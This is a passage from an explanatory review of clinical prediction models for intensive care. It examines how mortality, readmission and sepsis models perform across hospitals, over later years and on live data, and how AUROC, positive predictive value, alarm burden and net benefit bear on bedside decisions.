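- The first model has 42 inputs, mostly the latest recorded values, such as the last heart rate before hour 48.
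- The second has 326. It adds trajectories, which summarise how each measurement rose, fell or varied over the 48 hours.
- The third has 510. It adds observation patterns, which describe when and how often staff took the measurements.

Pike trained the models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients from the Boston hospital, then tested them first on 21,682 patients treated there from 2013 onwards and second on 43,878 eICU patients at 204 other hospitals.

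The main measure was log loss, where lower is better. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient dies, a predicted risk of 80% adds 0.22 to the sum and a predicted risk of 10% adds 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the loss most.

| Inputs | Log loss, same hospital | AUROC, same hospital | Log loss, eICU | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
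| Latest values | 0.298 | 0.849 | 0.309 | 0.790 |
| + trajectories | 0.284 | 0.870 | 0.294 | 0.819 |
| + observation patterns | 0.279 | 0.876 | 0.295 | 0.818 |

Trajectories helped in both tests. They lowered the log loss at 91% of the 79 eICU hospitals with enough patients and deaths for a separate comparison. They also helped in eICU all 30 times Pike retrained the models on a random resample of the Boston patients.

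Observation patterns brought a further, smaller gain at the Boston hospital but no clear gain in eICU, where the log loss rose by 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to +0.004). When every hospital counted equally, the patterns made predictions slightly but significantly worse. They helped at 57% of the 79 larger hospitals and in 11 of the 30 resamples. Adding the later Boston patients to the training data did not clearly help either.

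When Pike trained the models on eICU, however, observation patterns lowered the log loss by 0.004 at eICU hospitals that had contributed no training data, and by 0.005 and 0.004 on the two sets of Boston patients. The patterns still helped in Boston after Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so eICU's larger size does not fully explain the difference.

A plausible explanation is that a model trained at one hospital learns that hospital's routines, while a model trained at many can learn only what extra measurements mean at most of those hospitals. Pike favours this explanation but can't confirm it, because the two databases also differ in their patients and in how they define some variables. The training runs on eICU were also not part of the original plan.

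Two other 2026 studies that Pike cites are consistent with the main result. In one, observation patterns made models that predict death from sepsis less reliable in a new database. In the other, adding observation patterns to trajectories did little to improve predictions of kidney injury in intensive care.

The layers don't fully separate the patient's condition from the staff's actions. Calculating a trajectory takes at least two measurements, so even the trajectory depends on how often staff chose to measure. Pike also notes that each layer changes the size of the model, so the differences don't isolate the effect of any single input.

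### When measurements go missing

Pike also tested what happens when the measurements change but the patients stay the same. One test deleted the last 12 hours of measurements before the prediction, as might happen if a data feed failed. A comparison test deleted the same number of measurements at random, so the two tests differed only in which measurements were missing.

In eICU, deleting the latest 12 hours of measurements raised the log loss more than random deletion did. The difference was 0.007 for the model with trajectories and 0.032 for the model that also had observation patterns. The larger difference is about twice the improvement from adding trajectories. A model trained on observation patterns may treat 12 hours without measurements as a sign that staff were not worried about the patient.

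Fewer measurements overall had a similar effect. Within eICU, Pike trained models on complete records, then deleted measurements at random from the test records. With half the measurements left, observation patterns no longer clearly improved predictions, and with a quarter left, they made predictions worse.

Retraining on equally sparse records restored the benefit in both cases, so the measurement patterns were still informative once the model had learned which were normal. But the retrained models did worse on complete records. Adjusting the predicted probabilities without retraining was enough when half the measurements remained, but not when the last 12 hours were missing.

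These deletions are artificial, because staff who measure less often choose which measurements to skip, usually those of patients who seem well. Deleting measurements also removes information about the patient's condition, which is why even the model with only the latest values got worse.

### Accuracy before anyone has acted

These experiments show whether observation patterns improve a score, but not whether the model could warn a doctor who isn't yet worried. A more direct test uses only predictions made before staff acted.

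*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, predicted sepsis before clinicians first suspected it. The study counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign of suspicion. It used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, so the results describe the model as it was then. The patients came from the whole hospital, and 4.9% developed sepsis.

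| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row has little clinical meaning because it includes predictions made after sepsis had begun. The second row is the usual test, but in 85% of sepsis cases staff had acted before the patient met the definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset time set by a standard definition, which may explain why staff often act before the definition is met.

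Before staff had acted, the Epic model did no better than chance. Part of the drop occurred because less information is available early in a stay. To separate this effect from reliance on staff's orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, patient details and past visits, with no orders from the current stay. Between the second and third tests, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction was therefore harder for both models, and the Epic model's larger drop is consistent with some reliance on orders.

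The scoring method may also have lowered the last figure. Kamran and colleagues scored each patient by the highest prediction so far, which makes high scores more likely in longer records. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within five hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the scoring covered more hours for patients without sepsis, this would help explain the AUROC below 0.5.

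Nobody appears to have published the same test for death in the ICU or for readmission. It would be harder to design because intensive care patients are treated from the moment they arrive, which leaves no period before staff act. A team could count only the predictions made before the first major escalation, such as a new ventilator or a first drug to support blood pressure. For readmission, it could ask doctors to record their own estimate of the risk at discharge, then check whether the model improves on it. Without such a test, a high AUROC for ICU death doesn't show how often the model identifies a patient in danger whom staff had not already recognised.

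### Should a model use these signals?

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that there is nothing improper about using signals from the staff's actions, since human experts rely on the same kind of information. A radiologist wants to know who ordered the scan and why, and a pathologist wants to know what led to the biopsy. The paper also warns that these signals are so common in hospital data that removing all of them could ruin a model's accuracy. Agniel and colleagues similarly argue that an order placed at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and examination of the patient, much of which is recorded nowhere else. They recommend including such signals explicitly and updating the model as practice changes.

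The case for using models of doctors' actions is strongest when the person reading the prediction doesn't already know what the bedside doctor thinks. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using them for staffing and bed planning, where a manager needs a summary of many doctors' judgements. They also suggest comparing such a model with one that uses only direct evidence, such as a scan. If the first gives a low risk and the second a high one, either the doctor has missed something or the second model is wrong, and both possibilities are worth checking.

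The argument against using observation patterns as inputs is that staff can suddenly change their habits. A hospital may cut routine blood tests to save money, add lactate to the standard admission tests or connect monitors that record automatically. Each of these changes the observation pattern even though patients are no more or less ill. The same problem arises when a model is used at another hospital. A model's predictions can even affect its own inputs if staff order more tests for patients with a high predicted risk.

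Leaving out observation patterns seems to make predictions of death at 48 hours only slightly worse. In Pike's test at the Boston hospital, the AUROC was 0.870 without them and 0.876 with them. A hospital that trains a model only on its own records loses very little by omitting them, and avoids much of the damage to its predictions if a data feed fails. A team with records from many hospitals has better reason to keep them, provided that it also tests the model on records with fewer measurements.

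## Do results hold in other hospitals, in later years and on live data?

When a hospital adopts a model built elsewhere, its patients, routines and record-system codes may all differ from those in the training data. The first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, built by Homer Warner in 1961, failed on data from elsewhere, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. Patients, routines and codes also change over the years within one hospital, and a live data feed can differ from the stored copy of the same records.

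External validation tests a model on patients from other hospitals, and temporal validation tests it on patients from later years. A silent trial runs the model on live data while hiding its output from staff. Each test should measure both AUROC and calibration.

### Death: from Boston to 205 other hospitals

One of the more thorough recent tests, by Uddin and colleagues in August 2026, corrected an error in their earlier model. That model had outperformed simpler ones, but an audit then found that its inputs included each patient's total length of stay in the ICU, which leaked information about the outcome because longer stays went with more deaths. Without this input, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834. The team also changed the scaling of other inputs at the same time, so it is uncertain how much of the drop came from removing the leak.

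The corrected test used several models trained on Boston patients from 2008 to 2016 and applied them, without retraining, to 54,696 eICU patients who were still in intensive care after 48 hours. The eICU data fall within the training years, so this test mainly measures how the models perform in other hospitals, not in later years.

| Model | AUROC, Boston 2020–2022 | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.903 | 0.819 |
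| Neural network | 0.896 | 0.809 |
| Neural network, earlier design | 0.846 | 0.699 |
| Logistic regression | 0.887 | 0.729 |

All four models did worse in eICU, with AUROC falling by between 0.084 for gradient boosting and 0.158 for logistic regression. The earlier network put all variables on one scale without labelling them, so it could distinguish a heart rate from an oxygen saturation only by the number itself. Fixing this flaw raised the AUROC by 0.05 in Boston and by 0.11 in eICU, so a test in Boston alone would have understated its effect.

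Averaging the predictions of five copies of the network, each trained from a different random start, also helped. On the 48,184 eICU stays with an APACHE IVa prediction, the average reached an AUROC of 0.825, the same as gradient boosting, compared with 0.788 for APACHE IVa. APACHE IVa uses one less day of data, but it includes the admission diagnosis and chronic illnesses, which the network does not use.

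The network's advantage depended on whether staff had recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness. Nurses in Boston charted it for 99% of patients, but only 65% of the eICU patients had a score. The network's AUROC was 0.852 for patients with a score and 0.775 for those without. APACHE IVa did better in the second group, at 0.795, because it has its own neurological assessment.

Calibration worsened more than the ranking did. The network's raw probabilities were far too high everywhere, because Uddin and colleagues had trained it on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors. They corrected the probabilities using Boston patients and measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. The slope was 0.90 to 0.98 in Boston but 0.72 in eICU. At a slope of 0.72, a patient whose predicted odds of death are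 ten times another's has actual odds only about five times as high.

Gradient boosting had a better slope in eICU (0.84), but it overestimated risk overall: the actual odds of death were about a third lower than predicted. The two models had almost the same AUROC, so a hospital that compared them only on AUROC would not see that their probabilities need different corrections.

### From one hospital to another

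A hospital adopting a model needs to know how well the model will perform there, but the eICU figures combine many hospitals. Across the 115 eICU hospitals with enough patients and deaths to assess individually, the middle half of the network's AUROCs ranged from 0.776 to 0.858.

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained a logistic regression at each of the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays, using the inputs of the SAPS II score, and tested each model at the other hospitals. There, the median AUROC was 0.801 and the median calibration slope was 0.85. AUROC was typically 0.018 lower than at the model's own hospital, but the middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032. AUROC can rise because some hospitals have more patients whose outcome is easy to predict.

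When Singh and colleagues grouped the hospitals into four US regions, models trained in one region and tested in another had a similar AUROC (0.804) but a much better calibration slope (0.97). The improvement could come from combining hospitals or from training each model on 5,000 stays instead of 1,631.

Models can lose more performance when they are moved between countries. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, exchanged models between MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston, and a surgical intensive care service in Dresden with 25,062 patients. The models used 28 vital signs, laboratory values and patient details, but not treatments, because these vary more between hospitals. For death in the ICU, the best models had AUROCs of 0.90 in Dresden and 0.89 in Boston when tested on patients from the hospital where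 they were trained. Moving models to the other hospital lowered the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the type of model, and the losses were similar in both directions.

The Dresden team plotted how each input affected each model's predicted risk of death. Heart rate had nearly the same effect in both hospitals' models. Breathing a lower concentration of oxygen raised the predicted risk in the Boston models but lowered it in the Dresden models. A likely reason is that Dresden staff record ordinary room air as 21% oxygen for patients who aren't on a ventilator. Albumin, a blood protein, also had opposite effects, but its values were similar in the two hospitals, so comparing averages would have missed the problem.

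Bohlen and colleagues conclude that simpler models transfer better. Logistic regression lost the least performance when moved to a new hospital, and a model that adds up one fitted curve per input gave the best mortality predictions there. In the test by Uddin and colleagues, however, logistic regression lost nearly twice as much performance as gradient boosting. The inputs probably explain much of this disagreement, because even a simple model can depend heavily on one hospital's habits if its inputs reflect them. The Dresden study by Bohlen and colleagues used averages of routine measurements, while Uddin and colleagues gave their logistic regression about 250 summary statistics, including how often staff measured each variable, and added markers for missing values.

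### Length of stay transfers worst

Bohlen and colleagues also predicted, from the first day's data, whether a patient would stay at least seven days. Gradient boosting trained in Boston had an AUROC of 0.78 there but only 0.58 in Dresden. Even logistic regression's AUROC fell by 0.15. When models trained in Dresden were tested in Boston, AUROCs fell by between 0.01 and 0.09, partly because they were lower to begin with, at best 0.74 in Dresden.

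The asymmetry suggests that the two hospitals differ in how they decide when patients leave. A model trained in Boston reflects the ward delays and transfer routines there as well as how patients recover. Hospitals therefore have more reason to require training on local data for forecasting free beds than for predicting deaths.

### Readmission in three Dutch hospitals

The readmission model that Dam and colleagues tested is already in use as a decision aid in three Dutch hospitals. They trained it separately on patients from Maasstad Ziekenhuis in Rotterdam, OLVG in Amsterdam and Amsterdam University Medical Center (UMC), and also on patients from the first two hospitals combined. The data covered 44,837 patients.

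| Trained on patients from | AUROC at Maasstad | AUROC at OLVG | AUROC at Amsterdam UMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.697 |
| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.740 | 0.705 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.765 |
| Maasstad and OLVG | 0.709 | 0.740 | 0.711 |

Amsterdam UMC's own model performed best on its patients, and the Maasstad model scored 0.068 lower. Training on data from two hospitals together narrowed the gap only to 0.054.

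Much of the gap came from heart surgery. About half of the patients at OLVG and Amsterdam UMC had heart surgery, while Maasstad doesn't offer it. At Amsterdam UMC, only 2.2% of these patients returned or died within a week, compared with 9.2% of the others, so a model can raise its overall AUROC by telling the two groups apart. The most important input to the hospital's own model was whether staff had measured a heart enzyme, which probably identified many heart-surgery patients. Among patients who hadn't had heart surgery, the model's AUROC was only 0.681, and the outside models came within 0.012 to 0.021 of it.

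The probabilities show the problem more clearly. Dam and colleagues left them uncorrected on purpose, to see how far they would be off. For patients at Amsterdam UMC they found:

| Patients | Actual rate | Own model | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Two-hospital model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 2.2% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| All others | 9.2% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 9.3% |

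The outside models overestimated the risk after heart surgery about three- to fourfold. Doctors who relied on those figures might keep patients in intensive care who could safely leave. The two-hospital model was almost exactly right for everyone else, so checking its average prediction for the whole unit would have revealed only part of the error.

The pattern is similar in American data, though accuracy is lower. De Sá, Gould and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning for ICU Readmission Prediction*, predicted readmission within 30 days. Although their model was trained on data from many hospitals, its AUROC fell from 0.672 on unseen eICU patients to 0.616 on MIMIC-IV. They describe the model as well calibrated, but they had removed patients who weren't readmitted until the two groups were equal in size, apparently in the test data too. The real readmission rate in eICU was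 4%, so good calibration on such data is weak evidence that the model is well calibrated for real patients.

In the Dresden study, models predicting readmission within 72 hours scored only 0.64 to 0.65 on patients from their own hospital. Bohlen and colleagues call readmission the most stable of their three tasks, but models that start this close to chance can't get much worse.

### Correcting the probabilities or training again

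A hospital can recalibrate or retrain a model developed elsewhere. Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities to match local outcomes. It needs data from relatively few patients, but it does little to improve how the model ranks patients by risk, because the usual methods keep them in the same order. Retraining fits the model again on local data and can change both the probabilities and the ranking.

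The OLVG model predicts an average risk of 10.0% at Amsterdam UMC, where the actual rate is 5.9%. Multiplying every prediction by 0.59 corrects the average but not the error in each group. Heart-surgery patients then have a predicted risk of 5.0%, still more than twice their actual rate of 2.2%. Other patients have a predicted risk of 6.7% and an actual rate of 9.2%, a larger error than before the correction. The hospital would have to correct the two groups separately.

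de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tried both remedies on an earlier version of the same product. The model came from Amsterdam UMC, where its AUROC was 0.78. On patients who left the ICU at Leiden University Medical Center in 2018 and 2019, it was 0.72, although the two hospitals are similar and only about 40 kilometres apart. Retraining on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015 raised it to 0.79, and adding two more years of data brought no further gain.

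Training on local patients may not explain all of the improvement, because de Hond and colleagues also added inputs during retraining, including the medical specialty and more measures of how ill the patient was. Even after training on local data, the models needed recalibration because their predicted probabilities were too extreme and, on average, too low.

Bohlen and colleagues studied how many local patients a mortality model needs by training models on growing samples from Dresden, with and without 55,832 patients from Boston. The Boston data helped when the Dresden sample was small, but once that sample was large enough, a model trained on Dresden patients alone did better.

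| Model | Dresden patients needed before Boston data stopped helping |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | About 500 |
| One fitted curve per input | About 1,250 |
| Gradient boosting | About 4,250 |

The first threshold of 500 patients looks surprisingly low, because at Dresden's death rate of 5.7% that many patients include fewer than 30 deaths. Beyond that threshold, a model trained on local data alone beats one trained on the mixture, but it may still not be good enough to use. The thresholds come from a single pair of very different hospitals, and data from a more similar hospital would probably stay useful for longer.

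### Differences between groups of patients

A model that transfers well on average can still perform poorly for one group. In the study of ten eICU hospitals, Singh and colleagues compared the share of deaths that the models missed among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients with the share they missed among all other patients. The two shares typically differed by 9 percentage points, with the middle half of the differences between 5 and 17 points. The models missed more deaths among minority patients in some pairs of hospitals and fewer in others.

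Chance probably explains some of this. With 1,631 stays per hospital and typical death rates of 4% to 9%, each test included roughly 60 to 150 deaths, only a fraction of them among minority patients. In the larger regional samples, the typical difference shrank to 4 points. Still, hospitals with a good AUROC and calibration did not reliably have small differences between groups, so neither measure can replace a separate check of those differences.

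Similar AUROCs across racial and ethnic groups can hide differences in how many deaths a model misses. Lyu and colleagues tested their pretrained model on 19 ICU tasks in patients from its own health system. The mean AUROC was 0.834 for white patients, 0.846 for Black patients and 0.850 for Hispanic patients. These figures measure only how well the model ranks patients within each group. If it underestimated the risk for a whole group, a common alert threshold would miss more of that group's deaths.

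The readmission model's performance also varied by medical specialty. After retraining in Leiden, it had an AUROC of 0.79 for surgical patients, who made up 79% of admissions, but only 0.62 for internal medicine patients. The confidence interval for internal medicine patients runs from 0.44 to 0.79, so we can't tell from the Leiden data whether the model works for them.

### Later years

MIMIC's shifted dates long kept researchers from testing whether models stay accurate in later years. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained special permission to use the real years of 21,877 stays in MIMIC-III. For each year tested, they trained models on patients from all earlier years.

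The models' performance dropped suddenly in 2008, when the hospital replaced its bedside record system. Heart rate had been item 211 in the old system and became item 220045 in the new one, so a model trained on the old codes received no heart rate data. The AUROC of a random forest fell by as much as 0.29 for death in the ICU and by 0.10 for a long stay. Most models did not recover quickly even with yearly retraining, because the old records still dominated the training data.

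Nestor and colleagues then had experts group the 181 item codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that heart rate readings from either system, for example, counted as the same concept. This cut the largest loss in performance to 0.06 for death and 0.03 for length of stay. Most of the original loss had come from the item codes rather than from any change in the patients.

Later work on MIMIC-IV, which starts in the year of the switch, found a slower decline. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a recurrent neural network that predicted whether a stay would last three days or more had an AUROC of 0.661 for 2008–2010, 0.623 for 2014–2016 and 0.564 for 2017–2019. A test that mixed all the years gave 0.658 and would have hidden this decline.

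Mortality models seem to stay accurate for longer when their inputs have stable definitions. Uddin and colleagues used a fixed list of 42 vital signs and laboratory tests and found AUROCs of 0.878 for held-out patients from the training years, 0.900 for 2017–2019 and 0.896 for 2020–2022. The last period overlapped the COVID-19 pandemic and had a higher death rate, at 15.1%. Calibration also remained good. In Leiden, the readmission model trained on patients up to 2015 was as accurate in 2018 and 2019 as one trained on data up to 2017.

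So a model doesn't become unreliable just because it is old. The results fit the pattern seen when models were transferred between hospitals, when predictions of length of stay worsened more than predictions of death. But the figures from Uddin and colleagues are averages over three-year periods, which can hide a few months of poor performance after a software update.

### Live data

A model that passes a test on later patients may still have been tested on stored records, which differ from the data a hospital's computers can supply during the stay. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured this difference at the University of Michigan. Their model predicted each day which patients across the whole hospital, not only in intensive care, would develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea.

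The team had trained the model on data from a research warehouse, where entries arrive between a day and a week after staff make them. That is too late for a daily prediction, so the team built a second feed that delivered vital signs, drugs and patient locations within eight hours. They also had to identify inpatients from the live list of occupied beds instead of the codes in the warehouse. The model then ran silently for a year on 26,864 hospital stays.

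The AUROC was 0.778 on stored data from the year before and 0.767 on the live feed, a difference well within the margin of error. The Brier score worsened more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. To find the cause, the team later extracted the live year's patients from the warehouse as well. They measured the effect of time by comparing the two stored years, and the effect of the data feed by comparing the stored and live versions of the same year. Most of the decline in performance came from the feed, although the live year fell in the pandemic.

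This is encouraging in one respect, because a hospital can repair a data feed more easily than it can stop medical practice from changing. But the result comes from one infection model that ran once a day. An ICU model that runs every hour depends much more on whether an entry arrives in twenty minutes or in eight hours. The 2026 studies by Uddin et al., Bohlen et al. and Lyu et al. all used stored records, and Uddin et al. say their model would need a silent trial before clinical use.

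### Do pretrained models close the gap?

A model pretrained on very many records might learn patterns that hold everywhere and so need less local data. Lyu and colleagues trained such a model on 127,332 ICU patients from Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston. The model generates 50 possible futures for a patient by repeatedly predicting the next event in the record. If the patient dies in 10 of them, the predicted risk of death is 20%.

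They then applied it without retraining to about 5,000 stays from MIMIC-IV and 5,000 from eICU, alongside a conventional gradient boosting model trained on the same health system's patients. Both models made their predictions 24 hours after ICU admission.

| Outcome | MIMIC-IV, pretrained | MIMIC-IV, conventional | eICU, pretrained | eICU, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.818 | 0.833 | 0.843 | 0.805 |
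| Death in the ICU | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.879 | 0.849 |
| ICU discharge | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.694 | 0.657 |

The pretrained model did better than the conventional model on all three outcomes in eICU but had no clear advantage in MIMIC-IV. Over the 17 tasks that could be scored in all three databases, the pretrained model's mean AUROC fell from 0.830 in the original database to 0.737 in MIMIC-IV and 0.763 in eICU. The conventional model's fell from 0.829 to 0.741 and 0.734. Pretraining therefore made the drop smaller in eICU, but most of the drop remained.

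The model's predicted probabilities also became less accurate on other datasets. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies grew from 3 percentage points in the original dataset to 5 in MIMIC-IV and 9 in eICU, and the conventional model's gap grew similarly. Part of the loss may come from sparser data, since the conventional model had 154 values per patient in the original dataset but only 55 in eICU. The eICU sample included only hospitals with fairly complete charting, so results at the remaining hospitals could be worse.

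Lyu and colleagues pretrained their model on data from one health system, so their test can't show how much pretraining on a wider range of hospitals would help. They describe a much larger model, CoMET, which was trained on 118 million patients from 310 health systems and generally matched or beat conventional models on 78 tasks. That result shows what scale can achieve within a large pool of records, but it does not by itself show how well the model would predict ICU deaths at a hospital outside the pool.

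Pretraining may help most where local data are scarce. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) pretrained a model on MIMIC-IV and eICU and adapted it to predict death in MIMIC-III. The pretrained model outperformed models trained from scratch when up to 10,000 local patients were available. This was an easier test than using data from a new hospital, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital.

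Another option is to use large language models, which can make predictions without local training. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) took a system built for children with diabetes and tested it on adults in MIMIC-IV. The only change was a new set of ten background sentences from the medical literature. For death within a year, the system's AUROC was 0.852, against 0.830 for the best conventional model. For readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.041 lower than the best conventional model's, and no method did well.

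The conventional models in that comparison had only 2,239 training patients, whereas Uddin and colleagues trained on more than 14,000. The result is therefore more relevant to a small hospital with few past patients than to a large one that can train its own model.

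## What does a good benchmark score say about a bedside decision?

A hospital can confirm a model's AUROC on its own live data and still not know what staff should do when the model flags a patient. The AUROC measures how often the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, but a doctor on a ward round must decide whether to move a particular patient today. The AUROC doesn't reflect how common the outcome is or where the hospital sets the cut-off, and both affect how much a flag should count in that decision.

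### A thousand discharges

Suppose 1,000 patients leave intensive care and 70 return, in line with the 7% average that Heo and colleagues cite. The hospital uses a readmission model with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.8.

| | Return to the ICU | Do not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 186 | 221 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 744 | 779 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Of the 221 flagged patients, 35 return, a positive predictive value of 16%, so about five in six flagged patients would have been fine on the ward. Of the 779 patients without a flag, 35 return (4.5%). For a doctor who knows only the average risk of 7%, a flag therefore raises the estimate to 16%, and the absence of one lowers it to 4.5%.

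The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be 38% if 200 of the 1,000 patients returned, but 5% if 20 did. Changing the predicted outcome from return within seven days to return within 48 hours can therefore remove most of the correct alerts, even if the model ranks patients just as well.

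A much better model can still be wrong about most of the patients it flags. *Predicting Early Unplanned Readmission to Critical Care Units Using Machine Learning* cites a pooled sensitivity of 0.711 and specificity of 0.899 for machine-learning models, against 0.607 and 0.699 for older scores. In the example, the machine-learning models would flag 144 patients, of whom 50 return (35%), and the older scores would flag 322, of whom 42 return (13%).

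Death is more common than readmission, but predictions of death have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues' model for severe neurological illness had an AUROC of 0.801 on eICU patients, but its positive predictive value was 30.3%, so most of the patients it classed as high risk survived to leave hospital. Families who took "high risk" to mean that the patient would probably die would usually be wrong.

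### Alarm burden and lead time

The alarm burden is the number of alerts that staff must check to find one patient who has the outcome. In the example it is 221/35, or 6.3. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review of early-warning systems in which staff had to check 4.9 patients per true case with statistical models and 7.1 with points-based scores.

A hospital can ask its staff how many false alarms they will tolerate. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, asked staff this before setting the cut-off for a model on the general medical wards of a Toronto hospital. Physicians and nurses wanted no more than two false alarms for each true one, so the team chose a cut-off at which 30% of flags in the training data were correct (the positive predictive value). In a later test, measured over whole hospital stays, the model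 flagged 60% of the patients who died or went to intensive care, and 34% of its flags were correct. The readmission model in the example would not meet the limit these staff set.

A model that runs every hour raises more false alarms. In the hourly version of the MIMIC-III benchmark, the patient dies within the next 24 hours in about 2% of predictions. In a 20-bed unit, the model would make 480 such predictions a day. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it would flag about 55 of them, and eight would be correct. Many of the flags would be for the same few patients, so a hospital could silence repeats, but someone would have to decide for how long.

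An alert also has to come early enough. Lead time is the interval between the alert and the event. In the Toronto study, the median lead time from a patient's first high-risk prediction to death or transfer to intensive care was 117 hours, nearly five days. The clinicians there considered 48 hours a useful window, and staff can't tell from a warning five days ahead which day to act. A readmission prediction has to arrive before the patient leaves and someone else has the bed.

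Lowering the alarm cut-off lengthens the lead time because a patient's predicted risk crosses it sooner, but it also causes false alarms for many patients who never get worse. A long lead time therefore means little unless the study also reports how many false alarms came with it.

### Where to set the cut-off

The next table gives three possible cut-offs for the same readmission model, assuming an AUROC of 0.72 and scores that follow bell curves of equal width among patients who return and patients who don't.

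| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Of these, return | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.50 | 521 | 56 | 11% |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.80 | 221 | 35 | 16% |
| High | 0.21 | 0.95 | 62 | 15 | 24% |

Nothing in the AUROC helps a hospital choose between these rows. The choice depends on how bad it is to keep a patient an extra day for nothing, compared with sending out a patient who then returns. Net benefit puts that comparison into one number:

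Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false ones and N the number of patients. The threshold probability pₜ is the risk at which a doctor would find it equally reasonable to keep the patient or move them out. If a doctor sets it at 10%, pₜ/(1 − pₜ) is 1/9, which means the doctor would accept nine unnecessary extra days to catch one patient who would have returned. At the middle cut-off, the net benefit is 35/1,000 − (186/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.014. This is the same net benefit as that of a model that finds 14 returning patients per 1,000 discharges with no false alarms.

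Any model should have a higher net benefit than either doing nothing, which has a net benefit of zero, or keeping every patient another day. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 discharges.

| Policy | pₜ = 5% | pₜ = 10% | pₜ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 21 | −33 | −163 |
| Low cut-off | 32 | 4 | −60 |
| Middle cut-off | 25 | 14 | −12 |
| High cut-off | 13 | 10 | 3 |

A unit with empty beds might accept 19 wasted days per correct flag (pₜ = 5%) and should use the low cut-off. A full unit that accepts only four (pₜ = 20%) should use the high cut-off, and would do better with no model than with the middle one. Whether the model helps or harms can therefore change from week to week with the number of free beds.

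A hospital can flag every patient whose predicted risk exceeds pₜ, as long as the probabilities are accurate. The outside models that Dam and colleagues tested at Amsterdam UMC overestimated the risk after heart surgery about three- to fourfold, so a 10% threshold there would flag patients whose real risk was around 3%.

Net benefit counts every correctly flagged patient as a full benefit, whether or not an extra day in intensive care would have prevented the return. It is therefore stronger evidence against using a model than for using one. Many studies don't calculate it. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 studies of ICU patients with sepsis, found that 37 included this or another analysis of clinical usefulness.

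### A discharge model and its doctors

Wu and colleagues built a discharge model with a good AUROC using 17,852 admissions to the Cleveland Clinic's medical ICUs between 2015 and March 2019. Every hour, the model uses 26 routine variables to estimate whether the patient will leave the unit and then avoid both readmission and death for 72 hours. The data exclude patients who went to hospice, to palliative care or to another ICU. Nobody can know all of those destinations in advance, so the AUROC doesn't show how well the model would work for every patient a clinician might use it on.

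Gradient boosting had an AUROC of 0.91 on held-out data from the same years as the training data and 0.85 on 509 admissions from April and May 2020. Between the same two tests, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.84 for a random forest, from 0.80 to 0.84 for a neural network and from 0.78 to 0.82 for logistic regression. Gradient boosting's lead over the next best method shrank from 0.10 to about 0.01. One possible reason is that some patients' records were in both the training data and the first test. The 17,852 admissions came from 12,809 people, each with many hourly records, and the article does not specify whether all of a person's records were kept on the same side of the split, so 0.85 is the safer guide.

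Physicians at the hospital decide at 08:30 each day which patients can leave. Wu and colleagues measured the agreement between those decisions and the model's predictions on 1,986 patient-days in 2020.

| | Physicians kept the patient | Physicians discharged the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: not ready | 1,590 | 120 | 1,710 |
| Model: ready | 187 | 89 | 276 |
| Total | 1,777 | 209 | 1,986 |

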